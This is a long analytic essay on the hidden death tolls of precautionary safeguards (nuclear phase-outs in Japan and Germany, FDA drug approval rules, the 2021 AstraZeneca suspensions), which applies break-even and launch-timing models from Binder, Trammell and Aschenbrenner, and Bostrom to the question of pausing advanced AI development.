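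Kim and colleagues' data end in 2012, and their before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes, such as people taking more care because they had heard warnings about heatstroke. The study by He and Tanaka follows the savings targets as they changed between regions and years, which separates the campaigns from other changes more effectively. Its estimate is probably the better guide to the campaigns, but Kim and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in the same country, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure. It is also unclear how many of these deaths to attribute to the closures, because the earthquake and tsunami had damaged power stations too, and Japan would have been short of electricity in the first summer whatever the government decided.

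Nobody could have counted these deaths in 2011. Death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause, and the estimates appeared at least eight years later. Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 to decide whether reactors were safe enough to restart. The authority was not responsible for the effect of electricity prices on health, and only the government could weigh that effect against reactor safety.

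According to He and Tanaka, the government first ordered urgent shutdowns in areas with a high risk of earthquakes, then suspended the other reactors over the following months as public concern grew. Stopping after the first step would have kept part of the electricity supply while engineers improved the defences at the remaining plants. The government could also have told elderly people to ignore the advice about air conditioning, which would have used little extra electricity.

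### Nuclear closures in Germany

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and planned to close the rest, and the resulting deaths came mainly from pollution. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine learning model on hourly records from German power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They measured the policy's effect as the difference between this prediction and actual output. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for the extra wind and solar power that Germany built.

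Researchers estimate deaths from the extra coal by working out how much pollution it adds to the air, how many people breathe it, and how much it raises their risk of dying, based on earlier studies of pollution and health. Each step adds uncertainty, and the last affects the result most. The 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12bn a year, with about 1,100 extra deaths. The published version gives €3bn to €8bn a year, most of it from deaths caused by pollution. The earlier death count may therefore also have been too high, unless only the value placed on each death changed.

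Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By 2011 the world's civil reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, with two accidents at the highest level of the international scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have such an accident about once in 900 years. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €180bn, so the expected cost of accidents at the eight reactors would be about €0.2bn a year. Even multiplied by a disproportion factor of 10, the safety gain is worth €2bn a year, which is below the lowest estimate of what the closures cost.

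But if an accident in a crowded part of Germany cost three times as much, the figure would be €6bn, and the test would require the closures under the low estimate but not the high one. Two accidents are also very little evidence for calculating a rate.

The Bundestag approved the nuclear phase-out and could consider any cost, as Parliament could for nuclear power in Britain. Information for estimating the deaths from burning more coal was also available. In 2007, Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. An official could have multiplied the first figure by the expected increase in coal power before the vote.

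In *Out of phase*, a commentary on the study, Deschenes (2022) notes that 81 per cent of Germans still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. He suggests that people who remember Chernobyl can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Germany too had a narrower measure available, which was to close its coal plants first and its reactors later while keeping the same plan for renewable energy.

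### Drug approval

In the early 1960s, thousands of children in West Germany and elsewhere were born with severe limb defects because their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress responded with a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it.

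In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major study of what the law had cost. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and predicted that about 41 a year would have appeared without the law. The actual figure was about 16. He also looked for a benefit by testing whether drugs introduced after 1962 were less likely to disappoint their users, and found little sign of one. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines would have. His main result is in money and does not include a count of deaths.

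Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law, which probably overstates its effect. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful regardless of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to correct for this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not passed a similar law at the time. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. They concluded that the American rules had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and so caused much of the decline, but not all of it.

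British patients did not always benefit from getting drugs earlier than Americans. Practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later. An estimate of lives lost to American delay would miss cases like this if it counted only the successful drugs.

Later research on the speed of drug approval counted both the lives or years of life saved and those lost. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also calculated that all the drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. The gain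 was therefore at least two and a half times the loss. A regulator that counted both sides equally would choose the faster reviews, while one that multiplied the 56,000 years by 10 would go back to the slow ones.

Philipson and colleagues estimated what the faster reviews were worth in money and converted the sum into years of life, rather than measuring how long people lived, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than it looks. The deadlines may also have caused harm. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Still, hiring reviewers is a cheap way to cut delay without accepting weaker evidence, and a regulator should look for measures like this before it argues about the value of k.

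### How strict should a trial be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat published a more direct calculation in 2019 to test whether the FDA is too conservative or too aggressive. A trial can make a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. The usual standard limits the chance of the first error to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues instead looked for the standard that would do patients the least total harm. They weighed the side effects of approving a useless drug against the deaths and disability from rejecting an effective one, and assumed that each drug had an even chance of working.

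For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was between about 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for many years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than the present rule. Patients with a deadly disease lose a great deal if a good drug fails its trial and little if they take a useless one.

The usual standard for approving drugs, which limits a useless drug's chance of passing a trial to 2.5 per cent, includes something like a disproportion factor. Suppose that companies test 1,000 effective drugs and 1,000 useless ones, in trials large enough to detect an effective drug 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit to 3 per cent, with trials of the same size, would let through five more useless drugs and about 21 more effective ones. A regulator that refuses this exchange treats approving a useless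 drug as at least four times as bad as losing an effective one. This may be right for a mild disease, but it is hard to defend for pancreatic cancer.

The result depends heavily on what share of tested drugs work. If only one in ten is effective, the same change would lead to the approval of about two useless drugs for each extra effective one. A looser standard could also encourage companies to test weaker drugs, which would lower that share further. The FDA does not apply its usual standard rigidly to cancer drugs, so the percentages overstate the gap between its practice and the ideal.

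The 1962 law required the FDA to judge the evidence for each drug but did not require it to count patients who died while waiting for approval. Under pressure from AIDS patients, the FDA made its rules more flexible. In September 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 taking the drug. The FDA let more than 4,000 patients have AZT before it approved the drug in March 1987. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards.

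Some of these drugs have failed the later test. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in 2011, after further trials did not show that patients lived longer. But the AZT case shows that a regulator can avoid many of the deaths from delay once a trial has measured the benefit. Until then, nobody knows whether the drug would help or harm the patients who are waiting for it.

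### Vaccine suspensions in 2021

Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. Doctors had reported unusual brain clots together with a shortage of platelets. Germany had seven cases of the brain clots among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when its medicines agency would have expected about one.

The European Medicines Agency published its first review on 18 March. In people under 50, it would have expected between one and two cases of these brain clots within two weeks of vaccination, and there had been twelve. It said the vaccine might be responsible, but its benefits still outweighed the risks. Most of the countries that had paused the vaccine started using it again over the next few days, but Denmark stopped using it permanently in April.

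Estimates of the vaccine's harms and benefits were available within weeks. In April, the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the clots the vaccine would cause with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks at that spring's low infection rates.

| Age group | Serious clots per million vaccinated | Intensive care admissions prevented per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 11 | 8 |
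| 60 to 69 | 2 | 141 |

A one-week pause for a million people in their sixties would lead to about nine more admissions, and it would prevent no clots if the same people got the vaccine a week later. The pause could help only if it changed who received the vaccine, and there was a good case for not giving it to people in their twenties. But at the peak of the previous winter's wave, the vaccine would have prevented 69 admissions per million even in this group, so whether to give it to them depended on how much virus was circulating.

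Faranda and colleagues used a simple epidemic model to estimate that the interruption in France and Italy would cause many more deaths than the clots, even on the worst assumptions about the vaccine. They described their figures as rough. The loss would have been smaller if clinics used the stored doses quickly afterwards, which was possible where they were short of vaccine rather than staff.

The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days in April 2021 after six cases of clotting among almost 7 million doses. Government scientists then estimated that resuming its use for all adults would lead to 26 cases of clotting over six months and prevent 600 to 1,400 deaths from COVID-19.

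Britain continued to vaccinate while it investigated. In April it began offering people under 30 a different vaccine where possible, and in May it extended this to people under 40. Germany paused its use of the vaccine before restricting it mainly to people over 60. Countries did not need to pause to find the narrower measure. They could have warned doctors about the symptoms and moved younger people to other vaccines while continuing to vaccinate the older people who were most likely to die.

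No rule prevented these authorities from comparing deaths from the vaccine with deaths from the virus. Medicines regulators routinely weigh benefits against risks, and the European Medicines Agency had recommended throughout that countries continue vaccinating, but national governments overruled it in practice. They may have feared that people would blame them for deaths from the vaccine but not for deaths from the virus, or that continuing would damage confidence in vaccination.

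In surveys by the polling company YouGov later that March, 61 per cent of people in France, 55 per cent in Germany and 52 per cent in Spain considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, many more than in February. Opinions of the other vaccines hardly changed. The surveys don't show how much of the change was due to the pause and how much to the clots, which would have been in the news anyway. Denmark abandoned the AstraZeneca vaccine but still vaccinated about three-quarters of its population by the autumn, so the decision did not destroy trust in the other vaccines.

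The loss was probably worse in countries with no alternative vaccine. The Democratic Republic of Congo had received 1.7 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine and delayed its campaign after the European suspensions. It later returned 1.3 million doses that it could not use before they expired. European governments were not required to count the people who might have received those doses.

### What carries over to AI

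In all of these cases, the deaths a safeguard caused were hard to see, while the deaths it was meant to prevent had names and news coverage. The same would be true of a pause in AI development. Allowing regulators to count the deaths a safeguard causes would not be enough, because European governments could do so in 2021 and still stopped the vaccine. It would help if someone estimated these deaths before the decision, as an official could have done for deaths from German coal.

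Narrower measures worked well when regulators knew who benefited most or where the danger was. Early access to AZT and the age limit on the AstraZeneca vaccine both kept most of the benefit. Giving vetted medical researchers a less restricted AI model follows the same approach. This approach depends on separating safe uses from dangerous ones, which is easier to do with a patient's age than with a scientist's intentions.

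The benefits of AI, however, are much less certain. Japan's reactors were already producing electricity, and trials had shown that the vaccine worked, but a new AI system might or might not help find cures. Drug approval is the closest of the three cases to AI, because the regulator must decide before anyone knows whether the benefit is real. But a drug that reaches its final trial has usually shown some promise in patients, while the largest claims for AI concern systems that nobody has built. A regulator that treated AI's benefits as being as certain as those of nuclear power and vaccines would overstate the deaths from delay.

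The worst possible outcome was also limited. An unsafe drug harms the people who take it until a regulator withdraws it, and the AstraZeneca clots affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000. A nuclear accident can ruin a region, but it cannot kill everyone. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes the argument by opponents of nuclear power that an accident would be so bad that no benefit could justify the risk. The OECD doubts this, given the record of accidents and the danger of climate change, and asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the cautious choice. That reply relies on accidents that people survived and could study. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no such record, so we can learn little about how cautious to be with AI from the evidence that Germany and Japan were too cautious about reactors.

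## What if delaying AI leaves other extinction risks in place?

Closing reactors and suspending vaccines led to deaths but did not change humanity's chance of survival, whereas delaying advanced AI might. An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or some future technology could cause human extinction, and advanced AI might make these disasters less likely, for example by designing vaccines within days or helping governments avoid a war. Bostrom expects the risk from technologies other than AI to increase. If he is right, a delay leaves people exposed to these dangers for longer, and the resulting harm includes some chance of extinction, which the safeguard is meant to prevent.

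People who favour a pause sometimes overlook the other extinction risks that would remain during it. The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society would stay as it is if technology did. The essay leaves open whether stopping is more dangerous than continuing. The answer depends on how quickly the other risks add up, how much AI would reduce them, and how much safer AI becomes during the delay.

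### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

Background risk, the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, accumulates. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, it comes to about 1 per cent over ten years and 9.5 per cent over a century. But if the main danger from superintelligence is that the first such system turns out to have harmful goals, people run most of that risk once, when they launch it. Researchers call the accumulating kind "state risk", because it comes from living in a dangerous state of the world, and the one-time kind "transition risk" or "step risk".

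Each year of delay adds to the total risk of extinction from other causes. Delay reduces the one-time risk of launching AI only if researchers use the time to make the launch safer.

AI carries both kinds of risk, as in Gan's model, because the AI systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause. A pause therefore adds less risk if it begins when those systems are weak than if it begins when they are nearly able to escape control.

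### Binder's model of when to launch

In 2021, Binder published a simple model of this choice. In it, people can build superintelligence whenever they like. With probability p the system is safe, ends all background risk, and gives humanity a long future. Otherwise everyone dies. Safety research raises p over time, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of the long future.

A launch succeeds if humanity survives until that date and the system is then safe. If S is the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance of success is

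**W = S × p**

Waiting lowers S at the yearly rate of background risk, b, and raises p. It is worth waiting as long as p grows by a larger percentage than S shrinks, so the best time to launch is when

**yearly increase in p ÷ p = b**

Suppose that a launch today would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that research lowers this risk by about a tenth of its current value each year, and that the background risk b is 0.1 per cent a year. In the first year of waiting, p rises from 90 to about 91 per cent. This gain is roughly eleven times the loss from background risk, so people should wait. The gain shrinks each year because less launch risk remains to remove. It equals the loss after about 23 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 1 per cent. By then the chance of a long future has risen from 90 to nearly 97 per cent. Background risk during the wait accounts for about 2.3 points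 of the remaining danger, and the launch accounts for about 1 point.

With these figures, waiting makes sense only if research lowers the launch risk by at least 0.9 per cent of its value each year. Otherwise, an immediate launch is better, even with a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Who chooses the launch date also matters. A government that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival would use that figure for b and launch after about a year, when the risk from AI is still 9 per cent. That could be rational for the government but far too early for humanity.

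The model assumes that safe superintelligence would end every other risk. It also holds b constant, so humanity eventually dies out unless somebody launches. Almost any gamble is then better than waiting forever. That conclusion would not follow if people could make the world safe in some other way.

### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Economists have asked a similar question about technology in general. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend much on safety. On this view, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the odds of survival in the long run. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that a higher risk each year may be worth accepting if it means fewer years at risk.

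*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once, so the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Faster progress lowers this total by shortening the time spent at every level. If progress stopped today, the yearly risk would stay above zero, and over a long enough period a catastrophe would be certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 would help only for a while, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

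That model doesn't explain why later technology should be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. As people grow richer, an extra pound of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government spends a growing share on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution or inequality does the same as a country develops. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly with wealth.

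In their simulation, the risk today is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance. On the same figures, a one-year standstill in all technology would lower it by about 0.07 points.

However, the model speeds up or slows down all technologies together, while other technologies could keep advancing during a pause in AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this difference matters. If safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of technological progress, accelerating the dangerous technologies can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. They also suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of research as a whole.

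Their results are also less clear for one-time risks. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, the speed of development doesn't change the total risk. A permanent halt is then safest because it avoids the later risks. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one by one, going faster increases the total risk, which is the usual complaint about the race to build AI.

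The abstract of the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes the risk-minimising growth rate as "typically positive". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, concludes from the paper that pausing only lengthens exposure to danger. But a passage it quotes says that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, so the conclusion is stronger than the paper supports.

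The government in these models is also unusually sensible. An online commenter on the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that becoming richer does not remove the fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes the world safer partly by leading to strict regulation sooner.

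### Why waiting costs the distant future so little

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. If people could eventually settle the galaxies around our own, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on Bostrom's most conservative estimate. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future could last a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years.

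This reasoning applies to people who care about the total number of good lives, including those of people who may never exist. It applies less well on a person-affecting view, because a cure delayed by 10 million years would come too late for everyone alive today.

Humanity would also be very unlikely to survive a delay that long if background extinction risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, since its chance of surviving even 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. If AI would remove all of that background risk, waiting about ten years would cancel the whole benefit of a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk. The length of a worthwhile delay therefore depends mainly on the extinction risk during the wait, and very little on the lost time.

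### The break-even for a delay

These ideas give a rule for deciding when a delay lowers the total risk of extinction. Let T be the length of the delay in years, b the yearly background risk, and s the share of that risk that AI would remove. Once AI arrives, the background risk falls from b to b × (1 − s). A delay postpones the fall, so humanity bears an extra risk of b × s in each year of the delay. If R is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance that AI causes extinction, the delay pays when

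**R > T × b × s**

With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, half of it removable, a one-year delay has to lower AI risk by more than

**1 × 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points**

This is one chance in 2,000. If a year of safety research would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, the reduction is one chance in 1,000, twice as large, so the delay passes. Binder's rule is the same comparison made at each moment, with s equal to 1.

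A regulator that applied a disproportion factor of 10 in favour of protection from AI would require the delay if the delay lowered AI risk by more than 0.005 points. The reasons for giving deaths from AI more weight than other deaths do not support a factor that large, and they seem even weaker when the same people would die either way.

The rule does not depend on how much the future is worth. Suppose extinction would destroy a future worth V, whether V is 8 billion lives or the trillions that Bostrom imagines. The delay gains R × V and loses T × b × s × V, so V cancels. People who disagree about the value of future generations can therefore agree on whether a delay makes extinction less likely. A one-year delay also gives up a year of settled galaxies, but that is about one part in a billion of V, which is too small to matter.

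V no longer cancels when the regulator also counts patients who die waiting for a cure. The higher illustrative figure for a one-year delay was 6.2 million deaths, or 0.08 per cent of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today raises the break-even from 0.05 to about 0.13 percentage points, but if a trillion future people count too, the same deaths add less than 0.001 points. The disasters on both sides must also be comparable. A nuclear war whose survivors could rebuild would destroy less than V, so it should not enter b at full weight.

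### How large is the background risk?

The most widely used estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Excluding AI, to which he gave 1 in 10, his figures add up to about 9 per cent, or 0.09 per cent a year.

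That is close to the 0.1 per cent that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change and that Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt for their simulation. The agreement is not good evidence, because Stern chose the figure as a rate for discounting the future, without measuring anything.

Other estimates are much lower. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 per cent chance, including 0.38 points from AI. The median expert gave 6 per cent, including 3 points from AI. Subtracting these medians gives a rough estimate of the risk from other causes, about 0.008 per cent a year for the superforecasters and 0.04 per cent for the experts.

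Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes seem to add almost no extinction risk during a delay. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the long survival of humans and their relatives that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

| Estimate of background risk | Yearly risk | Break-even for a one-year delay (percentage points, s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, upper limit | 0.0001% | 0.00006 |
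| Superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.004 |
| Experts in the tournament | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| Ord | 0.09% | 0.05 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 0.05 |

Only the figure for natural causes rests on a long record. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and engineered pathogens for less, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about either risk. More than a third of Ord's total covers dangers that nobody has foreseen, and it is hard to estimate what share of those dangers AI would remove. His figures cover a whole century, so if engineered pandemics become easier to cause over time, the risk this year is lower than the century's average. The forecasters were better at predicting ordinary events than most people are, but nobody can check their accuracy on extinction.

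The uncertainty matters when the gain in safety is small. The six-month hold in the earlier example lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. On Ord's figures, the break-even for six months is about 0.02 points, so the hold would make extinction more likely. On the superforecasters' figures, the break-even is 0.002 points, so the hold would make extinction less likely. But if safety research can remove one percentage point of risk in a year, a year's delay would make extinction less likely on every row of the table.

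### Would AI lower the other risks?

The share s could be smaller than half, or negative. AI might help terrorists make pathogens, or make governments more willing to start a war. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to advanced AI at about 12 per cent. Half of that comes from scenarios where people keep control of AI, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. If AI permanently raised these risks, every year without it would be safer, and a delay would need no further justification.

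Suppose instead that AI temporarily doubles the background risk, to 0.2 per cent a year for five years, until defences catch up, and then cuts it to 0.05 per cent. A one-year delay only postpones those five years, and it still adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. The delay helps if people spend the year preparing, for instance by building vaccine factories or screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the regulator should then include the resulting fall in risk in R.

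Weaker AI might also provide much of the protection. A pause in training would leave existing models running, and these can help design vaccines or look for signs of a new disease in hospital records. If existing systems could remove four-fifths of the risk that advanced AI would remove, a delay would postpone only the remaining fifth of that reduction, and the break-even would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 points. The online essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends "differential technological development", which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

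It's not clear how much today's AI can reduce other extinction risks. Some of the largest hoped-for benefits, such as helping rival governments keep an agreement, may need more capable systems. Existing models also help attackers, who need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everyone.

### The dangerous years before advanced AI

The background risk may be highest just before advanced AI arrives. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and criminals could have powerful tools before anyone had good defences. If the yearly risk in this period were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a one-year pause in the middle of it would have to lower AI risk by 0.5 points to break even.

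The timing of a pause therefore matters as well as its length. A pause during the dangerous period prolongs it, while an earlier pause postpones it. But safety research may be most useful late, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. A pause by all rivals might also lower the yearly risk by removing the reason to attack first, which a pause by one country would not do.

Some people respond that the world should get through the dangerous period as fast as possible. In another online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader objects that this probably fails if the risk peaks high enough, and is less clearly right if the peak is still far ahead. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the height of the peak makes no difference, because the world has to cross it anyway and crossing faster means less exposure. The objection is stronger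 if going faster raises the peak, as it would if companies skipped tests to stay ahead.

### Pauses that never end

A delay could last indefinitely if nobody can be sure of ending it. The essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* predicts that a world without advanced AI would stagnate permanently and could not protect itself from every natural disaster. With a constant background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 700 years, and would lose almost all of the future that Bostrom describes.

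If a one-year pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, that chance would be as bad as adding up to one percentage point of extinction risk, about twenty times the ordinary loss from a year's delay. A supporter of the pause would have to show that the chance is far smaller, or that the pause reduces AI risk by more than one percentage point.

A permanent pause is hard to imagine, though. Every country able to build advanced AI would have to refuse to do so for centuries, even as governments changed and computers got cheaper. Grace seems right to doubt that the world would go extremely long without restarting. A pause lasting decades is a more realistic worry. If a one-year pause had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, its expected length would be about six years, and the break-even would rise from 0.05 to 0.3 points. An agreement that expires unless governments renew it would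 lower that chance, but it could also end before the safety work was finished.

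## How much AI risk would people alive today accept to avoid delay?

A delay of a few decades would barely reduce the value of the distant future, but many people alive today would die before it ended. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, those deaths are a much larger part of the harm from delay. Bostrom adopts this view in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, and asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. His earlier work on astronomical waste put future generations first.

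### Launch now or never

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. He then supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

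**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the left side would be (1 − x) × 60, and launching would raise life expectancy only if x were below one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be two thirds.

Bostrom does not draw policy recommendations from this calculation or his longer models, and the calculation leaves out the most obvious alternative, waiting until a launch is safer.

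### When to launch

In his timing model, research lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Research reduces the risk at rate r, which is 0.223 if the risk falls by 20 per cent a year.

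The formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a little more waiting. If p is the current risk, research improves the chance of a successful launch by r × p a year. In the same year, a share m₀ of people die, and they would have survived a successful launch with probability 1 − p. Against this loss, people also live through the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. The gain and the loss are equal when p has fallen to

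**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a fifth of its value each year. The number in the square brackets is then about 2.04. Dividing its logarithm, 0.715, by 0.223 gives a wait of about 3.2 years, after which the risk is about 9.8 per cent.

The starting risk does not appear in the second formula, so with the same rate of progress, a starting risk of 50 per cent would mean a longer wait but still a launch at 9.8 per cent. A starting risk below 9.8 per cent would mean launching at once. With no progress, r is zero and the limit returns to 97 per cent. Binder's rule for extinction risk has the same structure, but Bostrom's version also counts ordinary deaths, which are far more common, so under it people should accept much more risk to avoid a delay.

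His main table covers starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent and seven rates of progress. Most of the waits are under ten years, and the longest are in cases where the risk is very high and falls slowly. (One entry seems to be a slip. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

The model probably overestimates how much people lose by waiting a short time. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population, because most people are at low risk until they are old. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait in the example from 3.2 years to about 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch to about 3 per cent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens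 the wait somewhat. At 1 per cent, it would be about 7 years.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom adds several features to the basic model. The table gives the best waiting time for two starting levels of risk when research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row after the second keeps the features of the row above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
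|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3 per cent, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

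Risk aversion matters because, as Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. His figure for risk aversion, taken from studies in health economics, implies that a person would refuse the coin toss but would just about accept a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining (discounted) years against a 40 per cent chance of immediate death. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the last row of the table may understate how long they would want to wait.

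### Tests and a late pause

In another version, Bostrom drops the assumption that the planner knows how dangerous the system is. The planner begins with no idea whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the planner runs a test. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails the test 30 per cent of the time. The planner launches sooner after passes and later after failures.

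In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

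The timing of a pause has a larger effect. Researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors, so Bostrom expects rapid safety progress just after a system is ready to launch. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three or four months and 25 per cent for the following year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and then by 2 per cent a year. A pause of about 16 months cuts the risk almost in half. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by only 5 per cent a year after those 16 months, it is best to launch when they end.

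Suppose the system is still five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. A planner who could speed up development would have the system ready immediately, pause for the same 16 months, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

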